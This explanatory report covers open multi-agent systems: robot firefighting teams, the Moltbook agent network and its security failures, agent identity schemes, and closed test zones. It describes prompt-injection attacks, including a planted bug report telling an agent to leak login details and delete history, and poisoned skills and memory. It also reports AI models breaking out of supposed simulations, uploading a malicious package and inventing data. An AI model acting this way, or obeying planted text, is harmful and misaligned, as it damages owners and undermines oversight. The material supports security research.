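*TANDEM* addresses a different gap between training and use. The critic has information that the robots will lack when they act, such as how much suppressant a teammate has left. *TANDEM* therefore trains each robot mainly on what that robot can see, and uses the critic's full view only when the two views lead to opposite conclusions about whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the more open of two wildfire settings, it scored 307, not significantly different from the 315 of MAPPO, the standard method it builds on. Two other established methods, QMIX and MAVEN, scored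 −60. Both scored below zero in the closed setting too, so openness alone does not explain their low scores.

### Teams and fires absent from training

A learned policy can be unsafe in situations that its training did not include, even if the software accepts the new input. PLATO's designers proved that it can process any number of robots and fires, but their proof does not cover how well it chooses actions.

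To measure this, Saleh Abadi and colleagues moved trained teams to larger grids without retraining. In the most open setting, a PLATO team trained on the 2×3 grid scored 5 on a 3×3 grid, where DICG scored 25 and DGN 27. A PLATO team trained on the 3×3 grid scored 50 on a 5×5 grid, where DICG scored 22. PLATO's performance on larger grids therefore depended heavily on the training setting. These tests changed the grid and the fires but kept the same three robots, so they do not show how PLATO performs with a larger team than it trained with.

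An international competition in 2025 also tested policies on wildfires that they had not trained on. Patino, Redder and colleagues (2025), in *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025*, report that the two best entries, both neural networks, had total scores of 11.41 and 11.36. The simple rule "fight the smallest fire" scored 11.35, not significantly different from either. In the most open of the three test settings, both entries and the simple rule scored slightly below zero. A third entry, which used a language model to improve its policy between runs, crashed in that setting.

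*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) describes a more informative test, in which drones chase targets with unfamiliar partners that may join or leave during a run. A second test keeps the partners and surroundings unfamiliar but fixes the team's size, so comparing the two isolates the effect of changing the team's size. Some other work uses a weaker form of openness. For instance, *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a problem in which the number of unfamiliar teammates varies, but the team is chosen at the start.

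Even a policy that adapts as intended can leave a hazard unattended. Saleh Abadi and colleagues give the example of three robots fighting a fire that needs all of them. When one leaves, the other two may turn to smaller fires that one robot can handle, while the large fire grows. This is sensible if the aim is a high score, since two robots cannot put out the large fire. But somebody should at least warn the people nearby, and the scoring does not reward a robot for doing so.

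### When teammates do not cooperate

In ad hoc teamwork, teammates can be unfamiliar and even have some aims of their own, but Rahman and colleagues note that it assumes they share a common goal and can act to benefit the team. PLATO and *TANDEM* go further by giving all the robots a single shared policy.

Suppose instead that R2 belongs to a contractor who receives 2 of the 4 points for the large fire, loses nothing if it burns out, and pays the equivalent of 3 points for the suppressant R2 would use. The contractor is 1 point better off withdrawing R2 after the first step, but the team's score falls from 6 to −2 if the others keep to their plan. Robots that cannot see each other's tanks, as in *TANDEM*'s tests, cannot tell whether R2 left to save the contractor money or to refill.

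A method that predicts teammates' behaviour could learn that R2 often leaves early, and plan around it. This would limit the damage but give the contractor no reason to keep R2 at the fire. The method would also fail if R2 behaved well until a large fire made leaving profitable. GPL is vulnerable to such a change because it assumes that a teammate keeps the same type from when it enters until it leaves.

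The competition also had a cybersecurity track, in which both the defenders of a computer network and its attackers could lose and regain access. The defenders' position gradually worsened under every policy. The only entry scored highest, but not significantly higher than a simple rule for choosing which part of the network to repair. The defenders shared a goal, so the track did not test disloyalty within the team.

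The fire service could require each robot to carry a sealed gauge, and refuse to pay the contractor for any fire its robot left while there was still suppressant in the tank. This would change the contractor's incentives without requiring anyone to predict R2's behaviour, but it works only if the service can set conditions for robots it doesn't own.

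## OpenClaw and Moltbook: language-model agents among strangers

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, at first set almost no conditions for the agents that used it, unlike a fire service, which can set conditions for a contractor's robots because it pays for their work. Its makers presented it as a social network for AI agents that humans could only watch, and within days it reported 1.5 million members. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant on its owner's computer.

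Moltbook was open in Hewitt's full sense. Thousands of people configured their own agents, often gave them access to real files and accounts, and let them read what other people's agents wrote. The evidence from it is hard to interpret, though, because nobody could reliably tell the agents from the people.

### How an agent joined

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how OpenClaw works. It runs continuously in the background and connects to its owner's messaging apps. Text files called skills describe how to do particular things, and a scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. An agent joined Moltbook as follows:

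1. It installed the Moltbook skill.

2. It registered by sending one request to Moltbook's server, without a password or any other proof.

3. Its owner confirmed the link by email and with a post on the social network X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes this link to a human as optional.

4. It added Moltbook to its heartbeat. At every check, it downloaded a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and carried them out, which usually meant reading the latest posts and perhaps writing something.

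The last step has no equivalent in the electronic fish market. The auction house decided which messages a buyer could send, but Moltbook's operators also set some of the agent's tasks, which the agent carried out on its owner's machine. On 5 February the operators shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes.

### Who was behind the accounts

At first, Moltbook did not verify that accounts belonged to agents. The security company Wiz examined the site at the end of January and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple script and register millions of accounts, because the site did not limit registrations. Moltbook's database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

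Later counts differ widely because they measure different things. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) both counted accounts in data collected from the site.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | End of January | Registered agents | 1.5 million |
| Wiz | End of January | Human owners | 17,000 |
| *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* | Early 2026 | Agents shown on the homepage | More than 2.8 million |
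| Zerhoudi and colleagues | To 9 March | Accounts that had posted | 120,811 |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | To 29 March | Agents found in the data | 175,036 |
| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | Version of October | Active agents | About 185,000 |

The homepage figure was therefore about 15 times the number of accounts with observable activity. The ratio of 88 to 1 is probably also a poor guide to the typical owner, since a few scripts could have created most of the idle accounts.

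Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern among visible accounts. They identified 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which were linked to more than one agent. They concluded that there were no "bot farms", in which one person runs many accounts. This conclusion seems too strong, because one person can open several X accounts, as in any Sybil attack, and about 71% of the X accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

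Moltbook later asked accounts to solve a puzzle before posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person could solve it by hand or have a language model do it. Passing the test therefore does not show that an agent is acting on its own.

### An open database

Wiz also found a more basic failure in Moltbook, which had not set rules about who could see what in its database. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to that database, which would have been harmless with such rules in place. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code.

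Anyone who found the key could read email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and the access tokens of every registered agent. Some of the conversations contained passwords for unrelated services, and the tokens let an outsider post as any registered agent. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January. Moltbook's first repair stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive data but still let them change posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz contacted Schlicht.

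Posts and votes from those first days are therefore weak evidence of what any particular agent did. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled all the tokens, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

### Human prompting

Some early posts drew worldwide attention. In them, agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and declare humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of accounts' posts to investigate whether people were behind this.

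An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in makes them uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while intervals of 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours give more than 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

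Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had spread widely. None came from a clearly regular account. Irregular accounts started the consciousness theme, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrencies. The phrase "my human", which many readers found striking, appeared in Moltbook's own instructions.

The timing method has serious weaknesses. Li uses the shutdown to check the method, but says in one place that accounts with irregular timing returned first and in another that accounts with regular timing did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts had irregular timing, although one of them had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person works. A script that sends its messages in batches can also produce irregular timing.

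Regular timing also doesn't show that an agent chose its own subject. Owners write files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, as 10a Labs explains. An owner could write "preach about lobsters" once, and the agent might then do so on schedule for a month. Li's firmest finding is the origin of "my human", because it rests on a document rather than on timing.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This is further evidence that owners often started the posting, although agents running on laptops could produce the same pattern because they stop when their owners close the lid.

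The clearest coordination Li found was probably the work of one operator. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li analysed, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

### Coordination and imitation

The agents on Moltbook rarely answered each other, which suggests that they were not working together. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment, and 91.4% of the accounts that started threads never returned to them. Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of accounts went both ways, compared with 22–60% on human networks. Nearly two thirds of the comments the researchers classified had no argumentative connection to the message they answered.

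Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a more positive conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. This is hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that 92.5% of the larger communities covered nearly every topic. The two studies may be measuring different things, since agents can copy a community's way of writing while ignoring its subject.

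Imitation could explain much of the similarity between agents. An agent reads recent posts before writing its own, so popular phrasing can spread without any agreement. Many agents may also have used the same underlying model. Only 1.5% named a model in their profiles, but 89% of those named Claude.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that activity and popularity on Moltbook followed some of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. For example, a few accounts and posts received most of the attention. Such patterns can arise without coordination, so they do not establish that the agents coordinated.

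### Changing the checklist

Some of the missing conversation had a simpler cause. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not include looking for replies to one's own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after several changes:

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
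| 8 February | Limits for an agent's first 24 hours, including three posts and 20 comments | Actions on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per newcomer |
| 14 February | A ban on promoting cryptocurrencies in the main community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
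| About 1 March | A new checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

They concluded that hard constraints worked, while general advice had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. For instance, agents rarely voted for comments, although the skill file encouraged it.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. The cryptocurrency ban was only a sentence in the skill file. Total posting was also falling at the time, so the share of cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. After the limits of 8 February, newcomers still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which suggests that Moltbook did not strictly enforce the limit of three. These are also before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly for other reasons.

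Moltbook's operators could apparently change what tens of thousands of other people's agents did by editing the instruction file those agents downloaded, without touching the owners' machines. This gave them a way to slow the whole system down, which open systems often lack. It also made the file a single point of failure, because anyone who took control of it could have given new instructions to every agent that downloaded it. Wiz reported access to the database, not to this file.

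### Departures and a sale

Most agents soon became inactive. Of the 53,809 accounts that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had done nothing for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. They compare this with human communities on Reddit, which keep roughly 50–60% of new users beyond the first week. Two days is a short absence, so some of these agents may have come back.

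These departures seem to have done little damage because hardly any agent depended on another. In the simulated haulage markets, a firm that dropped out left customers' orders unfinished, whereas an agent that left Moltbook usually left a thread it would not have returned to anyway. Moltbook therefore provides very little evidence about how language-model agents cope when a partner disappears during shared work.

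Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who valued it as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, an independent study with data up to 29 March, describes a site that did not check whether accounts were agents.

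The Decoder reported that existing users could stay temporarily. The site had 2.4 million posts by 29 March, and the October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers more than four million, so posting must have continued after the sale.

OpenClaw also remained in development after OpenAI hired its developer, Peter Steinberger, which happened before Meta bought Moltbook. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major September update that changed its security, memory, skills and collaboration features. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups, among other things, in October.

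### Why a stranger's text is risky

In the earlier cases, a bad newcomer could send false information or break a promise, but it could not easily change how other members made decisions. For example, a faulty sensor distorts a group's average, but the other sensors still calculate the average in the same way.

Language-model agents exchange ordinary language, whereas agents in classical systems mostly exchanged low-level data about their states (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026, in *Multi-Agent Systems*). Agents that are strangers to each other can therefore communicate without first agreeing on a format. But a model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and has to work out which parts to obey. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text that a model treats as an instruction.

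Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a typical scenario in *Clawed and Dangerous*. A developer asks an agent to summarise the problems users have reported in a software project. One report contains hidden instructions to send the developer's login details to an outsider and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so the computer treats each step as a normal action, and nothing unusual appears in the logs.

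The stranger in this example only has to write something that the agent will read, and needs no access to the developer's computer. The danger therefore depends on whether the model follows the planted text and on what the owner has allowed the agent to do, neither of which the stranger controls.

A stranger's post can also affect an agent after the stranger has left. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) explains that an agent with long-term memory may store planted text and act on it in a later session. Expelling the newcomer and deleting its post would not remove the stored copy. In gossip averaging, newcomers diluted a departed sensor's reading, but a stored instruction may keep its full effect until someone finds it.

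Strangers can also influence an agent through the skills it installs. The agent consults its skills repeatedly, so a stranger's text can have a lasting effect on it. 10a Labs found posts on Moltbook that encouraged agents to install skills from strangers, along with posts meant to obtain passwords or get agents to run commands on their owners' computers.

### How much harmful content there was

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.3% as harmful in some way, but most of these were only manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs says may be too broad. The share of openly malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, was 1.5%, and a security specialist also reviewed these posts.

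Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 7.2% of a larger set of posts and comments as malicious. They labelled each item by its similarity to examples people had already classified. The difference may come from this method, the period covered or the inclusion of comments.

Even at the lower figure of 1.5%, an agent that reads 100 randomly chosen posts a day would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one malicious post each day. Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions about trading and agent software, so an agent could not avoid them by staying out of a few bad communities.

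Votes did not help to filter out harmful items. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the ten accounts with the most harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. These accounts wrote a fifth of all the harmful items, so removing the accounts would have noticeably reduced the number of such items, at least until their operators returned under new names.

All these figures measure what agents could read, but an owner most needs to know how many agents followed a malicious instruction.

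### When harmful text spreads

If n agents read a post containing planted text, and a share p of them follow its instructions and repeat them in posts of their own, each affected agent affects np others on average. This number determines whether the text spreads from agent to agent.

If 200 agents read each post and 1% follow it, np is 2, so each post leads to two more on average and the tenth round produces about 1,024 new posts. If only 0.2% follow it, np is 0.4, and the text soon dies out after fewer than two agents on average have posted it, including the first. The calculation assumes that unaffected readers do not run out, so it describes only the start of an outbreak.

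A better model reduces p, but a larger or busier network can offset this by increasing n. With 1,000 readers per post, a p of 0.2% gives an np of 2 again. A limit on newcomers' posts, like the one Moltbook introduced on 8 February, slows an outbreak that starts from new accounts, but it doesn't restrict established agents that have already picked up the text.

### What newer models may change

The studies of posts rely mainly on data from January to March 2026, and some of what they found was probably temporary. The open database was an ordinary programming mistake that Moltbook fixed in an evening. Conversations were shallow partly because the agents' checklist did not include looking for replies, and more capable models with better memory may hold longer ones. Such models could also coordinate better, including for purposes their owners would not approve of.

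Newer models may also be harder to mislead with planted text. Chen and colleagues still argue that limiting what an agent can do is the decisive protection, because no test before release can cover every message it might read. They reviewed 50 papers, most of them preprints, and found much more work on attacks and benchmarks than on running such systems safely or withdrawing an agent's permissions afterwards.

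A model that better resists planted instructions can still expose its owner to larger losses if the owner trusts it with more money. Suppose a model follows one planted instruction in 100, and its owner lets it spend up to £500. The expected loss per attempt is at most £5. If a newer model follows only one in 1,000 but its owner lets it spend up to £10,000, the maximum expected loss rises to £10.

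Other difficulties come from openness and would remain whichever model the agents used. Strangers can still write to an agent, other agents' owners have their own aims, and the agent cannot see what instructions another agent has received. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems with rules agreed between organisations, and open environments with no central authority. Moltbook fell between the last two, because its operators could change the site's rules but had no authority over the agent owners' computers.

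Owners also update their agents' models at different times. Suppose 1,000 agents read each post, and 800 of them use a new model that never follows planted text. If 1% of the other 200, which use older models, still follow the text and repeat it, each affected agent affects two others on average, and the text continues to spread among the agents that have not been updated.

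## Identity registries, shared rules and closed zones: proposals for agents on the open web

An owner whose agent meets strangers on a site like Moltbook cannot read their instructions, update their software or switch them off. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, published a framework for the Australian government to help organisations work out which controls they still have in such places. It sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

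- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent, and trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

- Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules and share infrastructure. They may write the rules together or accept those of a marketplace.

- Open environments: nobody governs the whole, so an owner can trust a stranger only as far as it can verify the stranger's claims.

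The tier depends on where an owner chooses to use an agent, not on how capable the agent is. An owner can also change tier without noticing. For example, a shop that builds a service agent for human customers no longer fully controls the system once customers start sending their own agents.

### One purchasing agent in three tiers

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy server hardware for up to $20,000. The negotiations take several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's records. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay $14,000. Reid and colleagues use an example like this for the federated tier, but the same mistake could happen in any of the three tiers.

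Under singular governance, the seller might be another department with spare servers. The company can cancel the transfer, read both agents' logs and find the missing check. It can then require the agent to recheck its authority just before every commitment.

However, full control does not prevent every failure. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a second agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

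Under federated governance, the company buys from an outside supplier through a marketplace. The company can no longer cancel on its own, since the supplier may already have ordered parts, and it cannot read the supplier's logs. The marketplace can require each firm to sign a record of what its agent did, and can combine these records after a dispute. A signature shows that the firm stands by its record, but does not prove that the record is true.

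On the open web, a company's agent might find a seller through a search. The company may not know who owns the seller's agent, whether a person is answering instead, or whether three recommended sellers are really the same seller. It can still cap its own agent's spending, require a manager's approval for large purchases and keep its own logs.

| What the company wants to do | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
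|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what went wrong | Read every agent's logs | Combine its logs with the seller's signed records | Read its own agent's logs |
| Undo a purchase | Cancel it | Use the agreed cancellation period or dispute procedure | Ask the seller, or sue if it can find the seller |
| Test the system before use | Test all the agents together | Take part in joint tests | Test its agent against imitation sellers |
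| Stop a failure from spreading | Shut down all the agents | Ask the marketplace to suspend agents | Shut down its own agent |

The controls under federated governance exist only if the marketplace adopts them. Reid and colleagues compiled their controls from published research and conversations with firms and did not test them together in a working system.

### Narrowing the agent or relying on many authorities

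An organisation can stay out of open environments altogether. For those that enter, Reid and colleagues describe two options, which lead to opposite designs.

One option is to limit what the agent can do. The company could let it request prices for a fixed list of products and copy the answers into a form, but not pay or follow links. A manager would then make the purchase. A dishonest seller could still give a false price, but could not persuade the agent to send money.

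These restrictions make the agent less useful, because it cannot negotiate an unusual order or accept a good offer that does not fit the form. The manager's time also limits how much the company can buy this way, since 200 quotes a week at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Even so, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted generally kept their outward-facing agents within tight limits, and it was not yet clear which uses would justify giving such agents more freedom.

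The other option is to keep a flexible agent and rely on polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities make rules within one domain. For the purchasing agent, one organisation might verify sellers' names, another might collect ratings, and a payment network might handle the money. The company would choose which services to trust, and its agent would deal only with sellers that use them.

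Some of these services already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can tell that an agent made the purchase.

Polycentric governance covers only those who choose to take part, and agents can attack the services meant to check them, for example by submitting false ratings. It also has no single authority that can stop a failure everywhere. If a harmful tool has spread through three registries, each operator can remove it only from its own registry.

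Agents may also produce more material than people can review. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to AI agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The rise suggests that agents increasingly depend on software that other agents wrote, though AI authorship does not make the tools malicious.

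The largest gap that Reid and colleagues identified was that no widely trusted body issued identities to agents, although the technical standards existed. They compared this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that made security certificates almost universal on websites.

### How the Agent Name Service identifies an agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant to fill this gap by linking each agent to an internet domain name. It builds on the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed the original version, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, April 2026) presented a simpler design.

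Suppose a supplier runs version 1.0.0 of a sales agent at sales.supplier.example. The agent's full name is `ans://v1.0.0.sales.supplier.example`. When the supplier changes the agent's software or capabilities, it must register a new version, such as 1.1.0. The domain stays the same, so customers can link the new version to the old one's record.

The agent has two digital certificates, which are signed statements that link a name to a cryptographic key. The server certificate covers the domain and is the same kind that websites use. The identity certificate also includes the version number. A private authority issues the identity certificate because industry rules prevent the public authorities that certify websites from doing so.

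Registration works as follows:

1. The supplier sends a registration authority the domain, the version, an address where the agent accepts messages, and a request for an identity certificate.

2. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain by asking it to publish a particular code in its DNS records or on its web server.

3. The authority obtains the certificates, though the supplier can also bring its own server certificate.

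4. The authority records the registration in a public transparency log. New entries can follow, but nobody can change an old one without leaving evidence.

5. The authority sends the supplier the certificates and some DNS records to publish. One of these records points to the log entry.

The log relies on a hash function h, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes. For four entries A, B, C and D, the log's operator calculates

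root = h(h(h(A), h(B)), h(h(C), h(D)))

and signs the result. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies h(D) and h(h(A), h(B)). Anyone can then calculate h(C), combine it with these two codes and compare the result with the signed root. If the operator later changed A, the root would no longer match the one that others had saved.

A proof for a log with n entries needs at most about log₂ n codes, which is 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. Checking therefore stays quick as the log grows.

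When the company's purchasing agent contacts the supplier's sales agent, it can make three checks:

1. It checks that a public authority issued the server certificate for this domain, and that the sales agent holds the matching key. Courtney and colleagues call this level Bronze.

2. For Silver, it also compares the certificate's fingerprint, a short code calculated from it, with the one in the domain's DNS records. This works only if the supplier protects those records with digital signatures, which ANS does not require.

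3. For Gold, it also follows the DNS record to the log entry and checks the proof. It confirms that the fingerprint matches the registered one and that no later entry has revoked the registration.

The sales agent can check the purchasing agent's identity certificate as they connect, so both sides know whom they are dealing with. If the log is unavailable, the purchasing agent relies on the first two checks and records this. The levels describe the checks a particular client made, so a supplier cannot advertise its agent as "Gold". The company might accept Bronze for a $20 cable and require Gold for a $14,000 order.

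### Drafts and backers

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and published supporting statements from Cloudflare, Cisco, Salesforce and other companies. On 10 November the Linux Foundation (2026) took on ANS as a project, with support from 11 organisations.

The main commercial backer is GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Its engineers helped write the design, and it first published the reference software. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* also offers a search service for registered agents. GoDaddy would benefit if every agent needed a domain, as would Identity Digital, a domain registry company with a competing scheme called DNSid. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported that DNSid also links agents to domains, and that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers,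 had joined its advisory council. The companies' interest does not count against the idea itself, since most organisations that would run agents already have domains.

ANS is still unfinished. The April draft expired on 15 October. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) reported in November that the specification consisted of seven documents, none past version 0.2.0. The project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes these documents as drafts under active development. Developers can already run the software, but that is little evidence of how many agents use ANS or whether it prevents fraud. Figures in the April draft, such as revoking a certificate within five minutes, are targets, not measurements.

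Another Linux Foundation project, DNS-AID, helps agents find each other. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* explains that a client can look up an agent by name, search by capability or browse a domain's list of agents. ANS then adds checks on who runs the agent.

No law seems likely to make such a registry compulsory soon. Courtney and colleagues argue that regulators are moving in this direction, citing Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and a consultation by the US standards agency NIST. But Article 50 is mainly about telling people they are dealing with AI, and a consultation creates no duties. In 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator and an Australian-led group of security agencies also published non-binding guidance on AI agents.

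### What the checks leave out

Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent instructed to send $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has set up a convincing copy of the supplier's agent under a similar domain name. ANS does not fully solve this, because the attacker can register the similar domain too. If the payment agent does not already know the supplier's real domain, the attacker's agent can pass every check. A supplier can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company, but this helps only if the payment agent looks for it.

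They also describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. The log proves which version the supplier declared and when, but not which version is running, a problem the April draft leaves to future work. The heating firm whose updated scheduler cancels cheap jobs could therefore keep its old registration and pass every check.

Some of ANS's supporters claim more for it than its April design guarantees. The Linux Foundation stated in June that users could verify whether an agent's code remained unchanged. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, made a similar claim in November in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. The design supports these claims only if the owner reports changes honestly.

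The registration authority is another weak point. If one company runs both the authority and the log, it could register an impostor and produce a valid proof. Publishing the roots on an independent ledger would stop the company from rewriting old entries, but the false registration would remain.

A broader objection is that identity does not reveal intent. A seller with a valid certificate may still plan to cheat, and an honest seller's agent may follow instructions that a stranger has planted. ANS's designers accept this objection and leave audits and ratings to other organisations. Each application decides what an identified agent may do.

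The reply is that identity makes sanctions possible, because without it nobody can trace the logs of a failed purchase to the agent's owner. As with the fines for collusion discussed earlier, a penalty can be smaller if it is more likely to be imposed. If a registry lets buyers trace the owner in half of cases instead of a tenth, a penalty one fifth as large is enough to deter the same misconduct.

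This seems right for established firms, which have assets and a reputation to protect. It is less convincing for an owner who can buy another domain for perhaps $10 a year, so people would still distrust newcomers because names are cheap to replace. The penalty also has to fall on the owner, because nobody can hold an AI system itself accountable. This gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but the penalty comes only after the harm.

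### Permeable and impermeable agent economies

Even with reliable identities, it would still be unclear how closely agents' markets should connect to the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies agent economies in two ways. An economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many people's separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they cannot. This differs from the earlier use of "permeable" for organisations that outsiders can join.

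| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A supervised marketplace where agents spend real money | A test market with play money |
| Emergent | Personal assistants shopping on the open web | Agents that trade only among themselves because paying people is difficult |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge without deliberate design, and to be permeable to the human economy, unless people act to prevent it. Companies are adopting agents quickly, and new technical standards let agents from different companies work together. A completely sealed economy would have little value, because an assistant that could not pay a real hotel could not book a holiday.

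The third reason is that no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 2 by connecting its agents to the outside economy, and each connection costs every firm 0.05 by raising the risk of a shared crisis. Connecting leaves a firm 1.95 better off whatever the others do, so each has a reason to connect. But if all 100 connect, each gains 2 and loses 5, which leaves them all worse off than if they had stayed closed.

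The main danger is contagion. Tomašev and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. Agents that negotiate faster than people can react might cause similar crashes in other markets. More capable agents might also win better deals for their owners, which would increase inequality.

One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. For example, a company might let its agents convert at most $5,000 a day into it. If the agents' market crashed, the company could lose what it already held there, but its agents could not quickly spend the rest of its money trying to recover.

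The paper assumed the permeable default but did not test it. Later developments partly support it. Agent Pay uses ordinary bank cards, so agents' purchases directly affect their owners' bank balances. But the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept their agents inside the company or gave them narrow tasks, which limits permeability without any collective agreement.

### Closed zones that were not closed

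A company can close its own systems without waiting for others to agree. In principle, an agent with no outside connection cannot attack a stranger's computer, send money to an impostor or read a stranger's planted instructions. This makes closed systems particularly attractive for testing potentially dangerous agents.

A closed zone must actually be disconnected from the internet. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

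In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) found no attempt at concealment in these cases but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The belief that the tests were isolated probably made the error more dangerous. A hacking test involves actions that would be harmful anywhere else, so its safety depends heavily on the barrier around it. The models could have been a second safeguard by stopping when they saw signs of a real network, but their instructions gave them a reason to ignore those signs.

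OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that takes ten actions a second could still take 350 in that time, so the containment has to hold until somebody notices a problem.

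These measures respond directly to the failure, but they protect the outside world only during training. Customers will connect a released model to email, shops and other people's agents. Tests in a closed zone may also be a poor guide to what happens then, because testers have to guess how strangers' agents will behave.

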